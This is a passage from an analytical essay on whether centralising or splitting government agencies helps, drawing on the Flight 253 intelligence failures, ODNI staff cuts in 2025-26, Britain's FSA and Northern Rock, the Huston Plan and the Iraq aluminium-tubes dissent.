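| CIA | It did not send reports to all its own offices that needed them; a regional division did not search databases that held relevant reports; another office's search on the name was too narrow; its analysts did not connect the reports; it did not send a key report to other agencies until after the attack |
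| NCTC | Its analysts did not connect the reports; its watchlisting office did no further research |
| FBI | A wrongly configured computer profile kept an analyst from reports in the FBI's own systems |
| NSA | It missed chances to collect more information; it did not nominate him for the database, because its information identified him only partly |
| Several agencies | They kept him off the watchlists under a standard they read too rigidly; their analysts did not connect or pass on reports that partly identified him; they concentrated on threats to Americans in Yemen |

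Only the CIA's unsent report was plainly a failure to share information with another agency. Two others, the NSA's missing nomination and the reports that analysts did not pass on, were partly failures to share. Most of the rest happened inside one agency, or at the centre that Congress had created to prevent such failures.

### Who could have connected the reports

Officials disagreed about whether this was the same failure as in 2001. A White House review (2010) concluded that the counterterrorism agencies had failed to connect intelligence they already held. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that, unlike in 2001, the agencies had collected and shared the intelligence but had not understood it. The 9/11 Commission's former chairmen, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, agreed that the cases differed and described the agencies as "awash with data", according to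 ASIS International's *9/11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). The Senate committee, however, found some of the same systemic problems that had existed before September 11, as CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11* reports.

Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, two Republican members of the committee, wrote in additional views attached to its report that both the CIA and the NCTC had access to all the relevant reports, and that either could have connected them. This was a change from 2001, when the FBI agents looking for Khallad could not read the CIA cable that might have led them to Mihdhar. But the reports were still hard to find, because analysts had to search many databases one at a time, on top of their daily work. The NCTC's systems could not follow up every lead, so it depended on its analysts to remember one report when they read another.

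The NCTC also did not regard the task as its own. It told the committee that no single agency had sole responsibility for connecting such reports or for failing to connect them. Nobody at the NCTC had the job of following every threat. Its daily report covered only the most serious ones, and no single office examined the rest. This resembled Buzbee's regulatory commons, though it was not strictly a regulatory gap, because the law had given the NCTC the duty and the power to connect the reports. The 9/11 Commission had heard much the same about the Mihdhar case.

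Chambliss and Burr still wanted several agencies to analyse the same intelligence, which they called a valuable "check and balance". But they wanted one agency to bear the final responsibility. The duplication did not help in the case of Flight 253. Analysts at the CIA, the NCTC and the NSA were all worried about attacks in Yemen, so they all made the same mistake of underestimating the threat to the United States.

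The State Department could have provided a more independent check. It had its own duty to judge who was fit to enter the country, and it could revoke a visa without meeting the watchlisting standard. In practice it relied on the intelligence agencies to decide whether someone belonged on a watchlist. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought the department should have revoked the visa based on what its own embassy had been told. The committee recommended that the department use its independent judgement, but also that it accept the NCTC director's advice to revoke a visa. If the department followed both recommendations, the NCTC could in effect order a refusal, and the department could still refuse someone the NCTC had missed.

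The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. The reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others, and officials thought other threats were more pressing. A single case also cannot show how many plots the NCTC helped to stop, or how many the old arrangement would have missed. According to HuffPost, some intelligence officials thought the reforms had caused the lapses. That would fit Posner's prediction that centralisation would add layers, but most of the failures on the committee's list have simpler explanations, such as a narrow search or a badly configured computer.

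### The cost of wider access

Several of the committee's recommendations would have let more analysts read more files. For instance, the committee asked the CIA to open more of its operational messages to analysts at other agencies. A panel led by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, disagreed with one recommendation to widen access, but the committee stood by it.

Later that year, a leak showed the risk of wide access. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a classified military network and given them to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents. WikiLeaks and several newspapers began to publish them in November 2010. The government had put the cables on that network as part of its effort since September 11 to share information more widely, and Manning could read far more of them than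 the job required.

The State Department responded by cutting the network off from its cable database, which restored a barrier that the government had deliberately removed. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to watch their classified networks for misuse. A silo limits how much one careless or disloyal person can take, and pooling removes that limit. But a block on copying files in bulk would have prevented most of the loss and still let analysts look up the cables they needed.

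### The Director's office since 2025

Critics of the Director's office have long complained that it grew into another layer of bureaucracy. On August 20, 2025, the office (ODNI, 2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40 per cent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, called it bloated and inefficient and accused the intelligence agencies of abusing power, leaking secrets and using intelligence for political ends. The real cut was somewhat smaller, according to Defense One (2025), which reported that the office had fallen from just under 2,000 employees to about 1,500 and that losing another 200 would bring the year's reduction to about 35 per cent.

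The cuts continued in 2026. Gabbard left in June, and President Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no background in national security. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) quotes a source who said the staff being removed had no tasks or outdated ones. The size of the office is classified, but The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* cites congressional aides who put its July staff at little more than half the original 2,000. On July 26, Pulte announced that a fourth round of layoffs was complete. DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026) reports that he announced a fifth, "near final" round two days later.

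The NCTC lost few people in the reductions, but the National Intelligence Council, which combines all the agencies' views into joint assessments, lost about twenty, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed limiting the whole office to 650 full-time employees. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* (2026) reports that senior Democrats also saw room for reductions but objected to an acting director making large ones without consulting Congress.

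Coordination seems to have suffered, although the evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials. *'Little lily pads'* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a long turf war between the Director's office and the CIA. It says the CIA stopped writing joint assessments with the council in 2025 and concentrated on its own. Late that year the FBI withheld some intelligence from the NCTC for several weeks, after the NCTC's head tried to investigate the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. FBI leaders thought the NCTC was exceeding its authority. A CIA spokeswoman replied that the agency participates fully in joint assessments, and an official in the Director's office said the office still produced about as many as before.

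Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the SEC, became Director in August 2026. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, citing The New York Times, reports that he wants the office to return to coordinating the agencies. An official quoted in another version of the Reuters report, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), said that the CIA had resumed joint work on some assessments. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* (2026) reports that Clayton also became acting national cyber director in November. He therefore holds several coordinating jobs, and the office behind his main one is much smaller than it was.

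A coordinator who cannot command the agencies depends on the President's support and the agencies' goodwill. The CIA could withdraw from joint work because it still had its own director and analysts. Its withdrawal made the joint assessments poorer, but its independence meant that nobody running the office of the Director of National Intelligence could control everything the CIA wrote. However, The Straits Times also reports that some analysts avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation, and working in a separate agency does not protect an analyst whom the President can have dismissed.

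### Britain's single regulator and Northern Rock

The British reform went further, because it abolished most of the old regulators. The Bank of England, the central bank, supervised banks until 1998. Two of those banks collapsed in the 1990s, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International after a vast fraud and Barings after one trader's losses. The Labour government elected in 1997 moved banking supervision to a new Financial Services Authority (FSA), which by December 2001 also regulated insurance, fund management and securities markets.

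GAO (2009) set out the case for a single regulator in testimony to Congress. Large firms now sold every kind of financial product, so a supervisor that covered only banking or only insurance saw only part of them. A single regulator could save money by working on a larger scale and could quickly settle conflicts between aims. The public would also know whom to hold accountable.

Northern Rock, a bank in the north of England, tested these claims. It had grown quickly into the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender. According to a US diplomatic cable leaked in 2010 and reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the bank funded its growth with short-term loans from other financial institutions rather than customers' deposits. When those institutions stopped lending in August 2007, Northern Rock could not replace the money and asked the Bank of England for help. News of the request came out on September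 13, and depositors queued outside Northern Rock's branches until the government guaranteed their savings four days later. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The FSA had full authority over Northern Rock and had judged it safe. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that about eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel put the bank under the lightest form of supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. In October 2007 the FSA asked its own auditors to examine how it had supervised the bank since January 2005.

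*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) sets out the four main failings they found. Supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers on the weakness of its business model as markets changed. Senior staff had not properly checked the supervisors' work. Too few people had been supervising the bank. The FSA had not made sure its supervisors used all the risk information it held. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that staff kept no record of some key meetings.

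The last failing is a silo inside a unified agency. No rival agency withheld information from the supervisors, and no law stopped them from asking for it. The FSA's philosophy also made close supervision less likely. Its statement on the audit, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*, reaffirmed that a firm's own board and managers were chiefly responsible for its soundness. The FSA applied this view to every kind of firm it supervised, and there was no second bank supervisor with a different view.

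The audit is valuable because an agency seldom publishes such severe criticism of its own work, but it does not prove that better supervision would have saved the bank. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that the supervision had been unacceptable but that its effect on the outcome was "impossible to judge" (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). Jayanth Varma, a finance professor, read the published summary and found no clear evidence of lapses beyond those visible only in hindsight. Because the auditors had called Northern Rock an extreme case, he also doubted that the FSA needed to overhaul all its supervision. That objection weakened when the government had to rescue the far larger Royal Bank of Scotland in October 2008 and the FSA later admitted that its supervision of that bank had been deficient too.

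### Three authorities in one crisis

Defenders of unification can reply that Britain never fully unified its system. The FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank of England monitored the stability of the financial system and could lend in an emergency, and the Treasury controlled public money. In September 2007 the FSA knew the most about Northern Rock, but an emergency loan had to come from the Bank of England, which did not supervise it. Neither institution could promise depositors that the government would cover their losses. A rescue therefore needed the consent of all three authorities while the run on Northern Rock was growing.

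This reasonably explains some of the confusion that September, but it explains much less about the two and a half years before, when the FSA alone was responsible for examining the bank. Supervisors did not need the Bank of England's permission to question a business model or to record what was said at a meeting. Bad British deposit insurance law also contributed to the run. It protected only the first £2,000 in full, so customers with larger savings had good reason to queue, regardless of how many authorities there were.

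The Washington think tank Brookings (2016), which favours some consolidation of the American system, concludes from Britain's experience that a single regulator is not enough to keep a financial system stable in a global crisis. It adds that the British case makes it harder to blame the American crisis wholly on the number of regulators, but does not settle whether fewer regulators would help.

### The split of 2013

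The government that took office in 2010 decided to abolish the FSA. Since April 2013 two bodies have shared most of its work. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, checks that banks, insurers and the largest investment firms are sound. The Financial Conduct Authority, which is separate from the Bank, oversees how firms treat their customers and how markets operate, and supervises the soundness of smaller firms. A committee at the Bank watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.

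Australia and the Netherlands had used a similar "twin peaks" model before the crisis. Its supporters told GAO that protecting the financial system and protecting consumers can conflict. A bank that treats its customers badly may, for a time, be more profitable and therefore safer. Two regulators are more likely than one to argue openly over such a conflict, as the OTS and the FDIC eventually did over WaMu. However, they also have to coordinate.

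The British reform was only partly a return to dispersed expertise. It separated the regulation of soundness from the regulation of conduct, which the FSA had combined, but it also reunited bank supervision with emergency lending, which the 1997 reform had separated. The government accepted part of each side's diagnosis. It judged that the FSA was too broad to give enough attention to the safety of banks, and that separating the supervisor from the lender was a weakness in its own right.

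### What comparisons between countries can show

Economists cannot separate the effect of having a single regulator from everything else that happened in a country by studying that country alone, so they have compared many. Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, asked whether the structure of supervision before the crisis helped to explain how well economies withstood it. Their study, summarised in Bocconi University's *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*, covers 102 countries. They measured how far each country had unified supervision and how well it governed its supervisors, for instance by making them independent and accountable. They then used regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant.

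Countries with more unified supervision were less resilient, whereas studies from before 2007 had found weak signs that unification made the financial sector sounder. The result does not support the claim that unification protects an economy, but it is only weak evidence that it does harm.

One reason for doubt is that better-governed supervisors were also associated with less resilience. Independence and accountability seem unlikely to make a recession worse. A more likely explanation is that many countries with modern supervisory systems also had large banks with close ties to American markets, and so were more exposed to this crisis. The regressions can control for such differences only to the extent that somebody has measured them. The same shock also reached all 102 countries through connected markets, so they can't be treated as separate tests.

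Countries do not choose their regulators at random either. *The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas* (2014) examined 83 countries and jurisdictions from the 1980s to 2007, using event history analysis to estimate what made those that had not yet adopted a reform more likely to do so in a given year. Banking crises, and the choices of certain peer countries, made governments more likely to adopt the structures that international experts were recommending. If countries that have had banking crises are more likely to unify their regulators, unified regulators will tend to oversee the more fragile banking systems, and researchers who compare them with other regulators may blame them for problems they inherited.

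Another large study, *Who Should Supervise?*, covered 140 countries between 1998 and 2010. It compared supervision by the central bank with supervision by another agency, and agencies independent of the government with those that were not. Countries with an independent supervisor outside the central bank had fewer bad loans, required banks to hold less capital, paid savers higher interest and, more tentatively, had fewer banking crises. The study does not directly test unification, since an independent agency may supervise only banks or the whole financial sector. But its findings suggest that a supervisor's independence from ministers may matter, which a count of agencies would not capture. They also raise doubts about Britain's decision to return bank supervision to the central bank.

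GAO took a different approach and looked closely at five countries with sophisticated financial systems.

| Country | Structure before the crisis | Examples of government action in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | One regulator for soundness, another for conduct | Offered to buy mortgage securities and raised the deposit guarantee from A$20,000 to A$1 million |
| Netherlands | Central bank for soundness, another regulator for conduct | Took over the Dutch operations of an international bank and took on other banks' risky mortgages |
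| Canada | One regulator for the soundness of banks, insurers and pension plans; a separate agency for bank customers; provinces regulated securities | Bought mortgages from banks and lent to them through the central bank |
| Sweden | One regulator for banking, securities and insurance | Guaranteed bank borrowing and dealt with one failed bank |
| United Kingdom | One regulator for banking, insurance and markets | Put capital into banks, guaranteed credit and insured risky assets |

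The crisis reached all five countries, and GAO concluded that no structure had necessarily done better than another at preventing or softening it. Five countries are too few for statistics, but examining them closely shows that a country can be hard to classify, a problem that a large sample can hide. GAO classified Canada's system as integrated, although Canada had a separate consumer agency and left securities to its provinces. A researcher scoring countries on unification could reasonably place Canada near either group.

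Canada and Australia came through the financial crisis better than many other countries, and they had different regulatory structures. Canadian authorities credited their banks' caution, which had kept them largely out of subprime mortgages and exotic securities. According to testimony that GAO reviewed, Australia benefited from relatively strict standards for banks. Its regulator had also tested how the five largest banks would cope with changes in asset prices. The FSA could have set stricter standards for Northern Rock without changing its own structure.

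## Two cases of rival agencies as a check: the Huston Plan and Iraq's aluminium tubes

Separate agencies can restrain a leader by refusing to take part in a plan or by telling him that his facts are wrong. In 1970 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, objected to a White House plan to spy on Americans, and President Nixon withdrew it. In 2002 the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were right about the evidence, but the United States invaded Iraq the following March.

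### A plan to make the agencies cooperate

The fullest account of the 1970 Huston Plan is in the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The Senate committee's exposure of domestic spying led to the surveillance rules behind "the wall". Its staff conducted more than 40 interviews and sent Nixon written questions.

Nixon suspected that foreign powers were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The intelligence agencies found little evidence of this, and the White House concluded that their intelligence was poor. Tom Charles Huston, a young lawyer on the White House staff, blamed weak coordination and the limits that Hoover had placed on the FBI. His main ally was William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence work and wanted the White House to overrule his own director.

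The agencies did have trouble working together. The CIA and the NSA had relied on the FBI for break-ins and wiretaps, but Hoover stopped the break-ins in 1966 and cut back on the wiretaps. In early 1970 he also ended formal liaison with the CIA, because one of its officers would not say which FBI employee had given him information about a missing professor in Colorado. He later ended formal liaison with the other intelligence agencies too. Staff still telephoned and wrote to one another, but nobody thought this worked as well as formal liaison.

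On June 5, 1970, Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for a joint report on the gaps in their intelligence and how to close them. Hoover chaired the committee and Sullivan led the working group. Sullivan drafted a statement for Hoover to make to the other directors: "Unified, our own combined potential is magnified and limitless."

The 43-page report set out options for lifting restrictions, and in early July Huston recommended most of the strongest ones to Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. He acknowledged that opening mail was illegal and that a break-in "amounts to burglary", but argued that both were worth the risk. He also proposed a permanent committee of the agencies, which he privately considered the most important recommendation. The table compares his proposals with Hoover's position and with later events.

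| Method | Huston's recommendation | Hoover's position | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting Americans' international messages | Allow the NSA to do it | No objection recorded | The NSA, which was already doing it, added more names until 1973 |
| Electronic surveillance | Expand it | The FBI did enough, but other agencies could ask the Attorney General for permission to do more | The Attorney General lifted an FBI freeze on wiretaps in April 1971 at the CIA's request |
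| Opening mail | Allow it for selected targets | Opposed | The CIA, which had done it since 1953, continued until 1973 |
| Break-ins | Allow them against foreign and domestic targets | Opposed | FBI officials authorised domestic break-ins in 1972 and 1973 |
| Informants on campuses | Recruit more | Opposed | The FBI lowered the minimum age from 21 to 18 in September 1970 |
| Permanent joint committee | Create one | Opposed | A weaker committee began work in December 1970 |

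### How the plan failed

Sullivan expected Hoover to object, so he got the other three directors to approve the draft before Hoover saw it. Hoover refused to sign and demanded a complete rewrite. Sullivan persuaded him to state his objections in footnotes instead. The heads of the NSA and the DIA were furious because they had only approved a list of options, and the footnotes made it look as if they had recommended the options.

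As Prados and Nichter (2020) point out in *Spying on Americans*, the footnotes also meant that Nixon would now be approving intrusive measures over the objections of his own FBI. Huston advised Nixon to call Hoover in and win him over, but Nixon said he was too busy. He approved the plan through Haldeman on July 14, and on July 23 Huston sent the agencies a directive over his own signature. The DIA's director and his assistant joked that Nixon and Haldeman had not had the guts to sign it themselves.

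Hoover went straight to the Attorney General, John Mitchell, who had never heard of the committee or its report. Mitchell agreed that the plan had to be stopped. According to his later testimony, he told Nixon on July 27 that the proposals were "inimical to the best interests of the country". Nixon remembered Mitchell arguing that exposure was likely and the risk outweighed the benefit. In Huston's version, which Prados and Nichter quote, Mitchell warned that "Hoover's got all the cards" because he could leak the plan. Nixon revoked his approval that day. By the end of July 28, five days after Huston had sent the directive, all four agencies had returned it.

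Huston spent the next weeks urging Haldeman to reverse the decision. "At some point, Hoover has to be told who is President," he wrote. Hoover had unusual means of resisting. His agents would have carried out much of the plan, he had known Nixon for decades, and Sullivan thought his files made the President cautious. A less powerful agency head who wrote the same footnotes might have been overruled.

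The armed forces stopped another part of the plan before it reached the President. Haldeman had told Huston that Nixon wanted to use the military to gather intelligence at home. The military representatives and the FBI objected, and the working group listed six advantages of keeping the existing restrictions and three of relaxing them. Huston, who also thought the idea inappropriate, recommended no change.

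### Why Hoover objected

Hoover does not seem to have objected on principle to breaking the law. Sullivan recalled Hoover saying that he had approved burglaries and mail opening for years and would continue, "providing somebody higher than myself approves". Sullivan is not a neutral witness, since he had deceived Hoover about his own part in the plan and Hoover locked him out of his office in 1971. But Hoover's July 1970 memorandum to Mitchell supports Sullivan's account. In it, Hoover repeated his opposition but said the FBI would carry out the plan if Mitchell told it to.

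Hoover's colleagues suggested several reasons for his caution. Senate hearings in 1965 had made wiretapping unpopular, and better security at the FBI's targets made its agents more likely to be caught during break-ins. Hoover had also passed the normal retirement age and needed an extension every year, so he could have lost his job over a scandal. In his footnote on opening mail, he called it "clearly illegal" but also warned that the Post Office would leak the story to the press and damage the agencies.

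Hoover was also guarding the FBI's independence. Huston testified, in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), that Sullivan and his assistant expected Hoover to resent any outsider's comments on how the FBI worked. A permanent committee would have given other agencies a regular say in domestic intelligence. This fits Wilson's account of why agencies defend their territory.

Mitchell's motives are also uncertain. He testified that he opposed the break-ins and the mail opening, and that he had already turned down some of the proposals individually. But Hoover told Sullivan that Mitchell was also angry at being bypassed. The directive implied that agencies had opened mail illegally, yet Mitchell did not investigate. He told the committee that he had been happy to see the plan thrown out.

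### What continued without permission

The Church Committee found that the agencies had been asking Nixon to authorise things they were already doing. The CIA had been opening mail between the United States and communist countries since 1953. The FBI had known of this since 1958 and had given the CIA names of people whose letters it wanted opened. Yet all four directors signed the report to Nixon, which stated that the agencies had stopped opening mail. James Angleton, who ran the CIA programme, said he had understood this to mean only the FBI's programme, but the report made no such distinction.

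The CIA also ignored Nixon's change of mind. When Senator Frank Church asked why it had kept opening mail after the President withdrew his approval, Angleton replied that he had "no satisfactory answer". The FBI expanded its own surveillance, opening 4,000 new cases to watch every Black student union, whether or not the group had been involved in disorder, and 6,500 on members of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing student organisation.

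In March 1971 the heads of the CIA and the NSA again asked Hoover to relax his restrictions, and he refused. He also declined to assign staff to the new joint committee, whose reports experienced officers considered poor. But in April Mitchell lifted the freeze on wiretaps, according to Prados and Nichter, and the CIA supplied equipment for new listening devices. The agencies suspended this surveillance in February 1972, when Hoover was due to testify before Congress, so that he would not have to admit to it.

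Hoover's ban on domestic break-ins seems to have lasted longer. The Church Committee's staff believed that the break-ins after the plan's withdrawal had only foreign targets. But Hoover died in May 1972. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorising break-ins in 1972 and 1973 at the homes of people connected to fugitives from the Weather Underground, which had carried out bombings.

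Nixon could also go around the agencies. In June 1971 he told Haldeman to use the Huston Plan to break into the Brookings Institution and take documents. That summer his staff set up a small White House unit known as the Plumbers. It burgled the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. The CIA gave the unit some help. The unit could do much less than the FBI, but it did not need Hoover's consent.

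### What a self-interested check is worth

Hoover's objections depended more on the risk to the FBI than on the harm to the public. He recorded no objection to the NSA's reading of Americans' messages, and he was willing to let other agencies seek permission for wiretaps. He also allowed the FBI to benefit from the CIA's mail opening. Meanwhile, the FBI was running COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt political groups, and its targets included Martin Luther King. A check that depends on an agency's self-interest is unlikely to stop abuses that the agency can blame on someone else or expects to keep secret.

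Self-interest was still useful, because Hoover and the armed forces had reason to fear Congress and the press. The Army's representative, Colonel John Downie, told the first meeting that the Army would stay out of domestic spying. Newspapers had recently exposed its surveillance of civilians, and a Senate subcommittee was investigating. Downie later said the Army would have resisted far less if it had not been in trouble at the time. Neither Congress nor the press knew about the meetings, but agencies that feared their scrutiny argued for restraint. This kind of check probably weakens when outside scrutiny weakens.

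The agencies did not provide independent opinions. The directors of the CIA, the NSA and the DIA all accepted the report, and Huston could not recall anyone in the working group objecting that an option was illegal. Sullivan said that in ten years on the interagency intelligence board, he had never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was lawful. He attributed this to habits his generation learned in the Second World War. Shared training can therefore make agencies' moral judgements as correlated as their factual ones.

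Silos made evasion easier. The CIA and the FBI hid programmes from each other as well as from the White House, so neither could object to what the other had hidden. Huston said that Hoover would have had "an absolute stroke" if he had known about Operation CHAOS, in which the CIA investigated American dissidents' links abroad. Such programmes might have been harder to hide from the head of a single agency, but this would have helped only if the head disapproved. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, knew about the mail opening and wanted more of it.

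The refusal seems to have delayed or limited some abuses, especially domestic break-ins, but it did not make the agencies obey the law. It denied them a President's written permission, which would have let them expand such practices openly within the government. According to Prados and Nichter, the historian Athan Theoharis argued that the agencies had been exploiting the White House's fear of radicals all along. Nixon's brief approval also left documents that the House Judiciary Committee used in its case for impeaching him in 1974.

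### The tubes

In early 2001, according to The New York Times, American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. Until then the agencies had agreed that Iraq still wanted nuclear weapons but had not restarted its programme. The tubes were strong enough for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. They could also be used as casings for small artillery rockets.

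CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges. They thought the specifications were more demanding than ordinary rockets required, and pointed to Iraq's secrecy and the high price it was paying. National Review reproduces a passage giving the CIA's side, which says the agency brought in a "red team" of experienced outside experts to test the theory. The passage also says every agency agreed Iraq could modify the tubes for centrifuges, so the dispute was about what Iraq intended.

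The opposing case rested partly on the tubes' exact match, in dimensions and alloy, with those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA argued that inexperienced Iraqi rocket makers might copy a foreign design very precisely because they did not know which details mattered. The Energy Department also asked an American manufacturer for a quote on the same tubes. The quote was higher than the price Iraq had negotiated, which undermined the claim that Iraq was paying a premium.

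The Energy Department had particular authority on centrifuges because it was responsible for developing the American ones. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research had no comparable laboratories and relied on the Energy Department's experts for its technical view of the tubes. The two dissents were therefore closer to one technical opinion than two. Experts also disagreed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

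### A dissent in the October 2002 estimate

In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, a formal statement of their joint judgement. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reports that about ten agencies had one vote each, whether or not they had built centrifuges. The CIA won a majority with the support of the DIA, the NSA and several military intelligence agencies.

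Most agencies, according to the estimate, saw the tubes as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had "moderate confidence" that it was, and thought it would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The estimate also included the dissents. The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but agreed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Only the State Department's bureau disputed both points, so fewer agencies dissented on whether Iraq was rebuilding the programme, the question that mattered most to policy, than on the purpose of the tubes.

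Congress authorised the use of force later that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials played down the dissents when they cited the tubes in public. Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged the dispute in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003, but said most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. In March the head of the UN's nuclear inspectors reported no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets, and the invasion began later that month.

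After the war, American investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was 81-millimetre rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the information available before the war had already pointed to rockets. It also endorsed the State Department bureau's view that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case for reconstitution" (extracts on OnTheIssues, 2004). The committee was judging the agencies by what they knew in 2002, so its criticism does not depend on hindsight.

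### Why the specialists did not prevail

President Bush appointed a commission to find out how the agencies had been so wrong, and it reported in March 2005. OnTheIssues (2005) reprints its finding that analysts misjudged the tubes because they failed to do proper technical analysis informed by thorough knowledge of the weapons concerned. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* says that analysts concentrated on whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges and set aside the signs that they suited rockets better. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story", which made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

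The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It was not authorised to examine how policymakers used those judgements, so its finding does not settle whether officials would have listened to a different estimate. Some may have wanted war for other reasons.

Dissent can inform readers only if someone records it. The same estimate's claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on an informant known as Curveball, who had invented his story. Serious doubts about him emerged within the intelligence agencies before Powell's speech, but nobody passed them on to Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material. The Energy Department's objection was at least printed in the estimate, where a careful reader could find it.

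The Energy Department also lacked the kind of power Hoover had. The White House needed FBI agents to carry out much of the Huston Plan, but it could invade Iraq without the department's centrifuge experts, who could only try to persuade. In the vote on the estimate, they faced a larger group of agencies, many of which had less technical knowledge and had adopted the CIA's view.

A single agency might have handled the question better by giving it to the people who understood centrifuges rather than holding a vote. But its head might equally have sided with the analysts who suspected the tubes were for a nuclear weapons program, and then published one conclusion with no dissent. A single agency can arrange its own second opinion, as the CIA did with its red team, but it would also choose the experts and decide what evidence they saw and whether to publish their answer.

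### The selection objection

Neither case shows how often rival agencies stop abuses or correct mistakes. People remember the Huston Plan because Congress exposed it, and the tubes because the war proved the dissenters right. Historians have much less reason to write about an agency that blocked a sensible plan, or a dissent that turned out to be mistaken. Secrecy adds to this bias. The court record containing the Huston Plan stayed sealed until 2017, and about a fifth of the plan was still secret when Prados and Nichter published it in 2020.

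Hoover's own record supports the objection. The independence that let him oppose the plan also let him cut off the CIA over a personal grievance. In 1967 two NSA officials spent two and a half hours persuading him to resume some of the collection they wanted, but he changed his mind within days. An FBI specialist on Soviet spying told the Church Committee that he had no interest in the Black Panthers, a radical Black organisation, but believed Hoover's restrictions had crippled his work against the Russians. Some of what the specialist wanted may have been illegal, but Hoover's restrictions did not separate useful work from abuse.

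FBI officers similarly complained that the State Department, whose clearance they needed before investigating foreign diplomats, sometimes delayed or blocked cases for poor reasons. The working group considered asking Nixon to remove this requirement but decided against it to avoid a quarrel. The State Department's reviews may have prevented embarrassing mistakes, shielded a few spies from investigation, or both.

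Dissenters are not always right about weapons, either. In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered Iraq had been much closer to having one than almost anyone had expected. An analyst who had called the 1990 estimate too alarming would have been wrong. According to the WMD Commission, this surprise was one reason analysts were so ready to believe the worst in 2002.

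Despite the objection, the cases show that an agency can stop a President's plan for a time, and that specialists can be right and still lose the argument. They do not show how likely either outcome is, or how much useful work the same powers prevent.

### What would give a rate

To estimate a rate, researchers would need to start with a full set of plans instead of famous refusals. They could take every plan that needed the consent of several agencies over, say, ten years, and record whether it went ahead. Reviewers who did not know the outcome would judge, from what officials knew at the time, whether each plan was lawful and worthwhile.

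Suppose they found 200 plans, of which 10 were seriously harmful. If agencies blocked 5 of the harmful plans and 19 of the other 190, they would have stopped half of the abuses and a tenth of the rest. Most of what they blocked, 19 plans out of 24, would still have been acceptable. A government might think this a good bargain if the harmful plans were bad enough. But if the agencies had blocked only 1 of the 10 harmful plans, they would have been no better at stopping harmful plans than acceptable ones. Either record could produce a famous refusal. (These figures are invented.)

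The researchers would also have to look for evasion. Nixon's withdrawal of the Huston Plan stopped the mail opening only on paper, but a count based on official decisions would include it as a success. Inspectors with access to secret files would have to check what the agencies did. Even they would miss plans that nobody proposed because refusal seemed certain. In 1967, for example, the NSA's senior civilian decided not to take his request to the Attorney General because he did not want to ask him to approve something illegal.

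Dissents are easier to count, because estimates record them. Researchers could collect every estimate that includes a dissent on a question later evidence settled, and compare how often the majority and the dissenters were right. They should separately score dissents from agencies with special technical knowledge, and treat two agencies that relied on the same experts as one. Even if dissenters were right only three times in ten, a President deciding on war would have good reason to read their dissents.

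The best evidence would come from an experiment like the alternating bank examinations that Agarwal and colleagues studied. Intelligence agencies could randomly assign some technical questions to a vote of all the agencies and others to a panel of specialists, then score the answers once the facts were known.

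## The 2025 order to remove data silos in the US government

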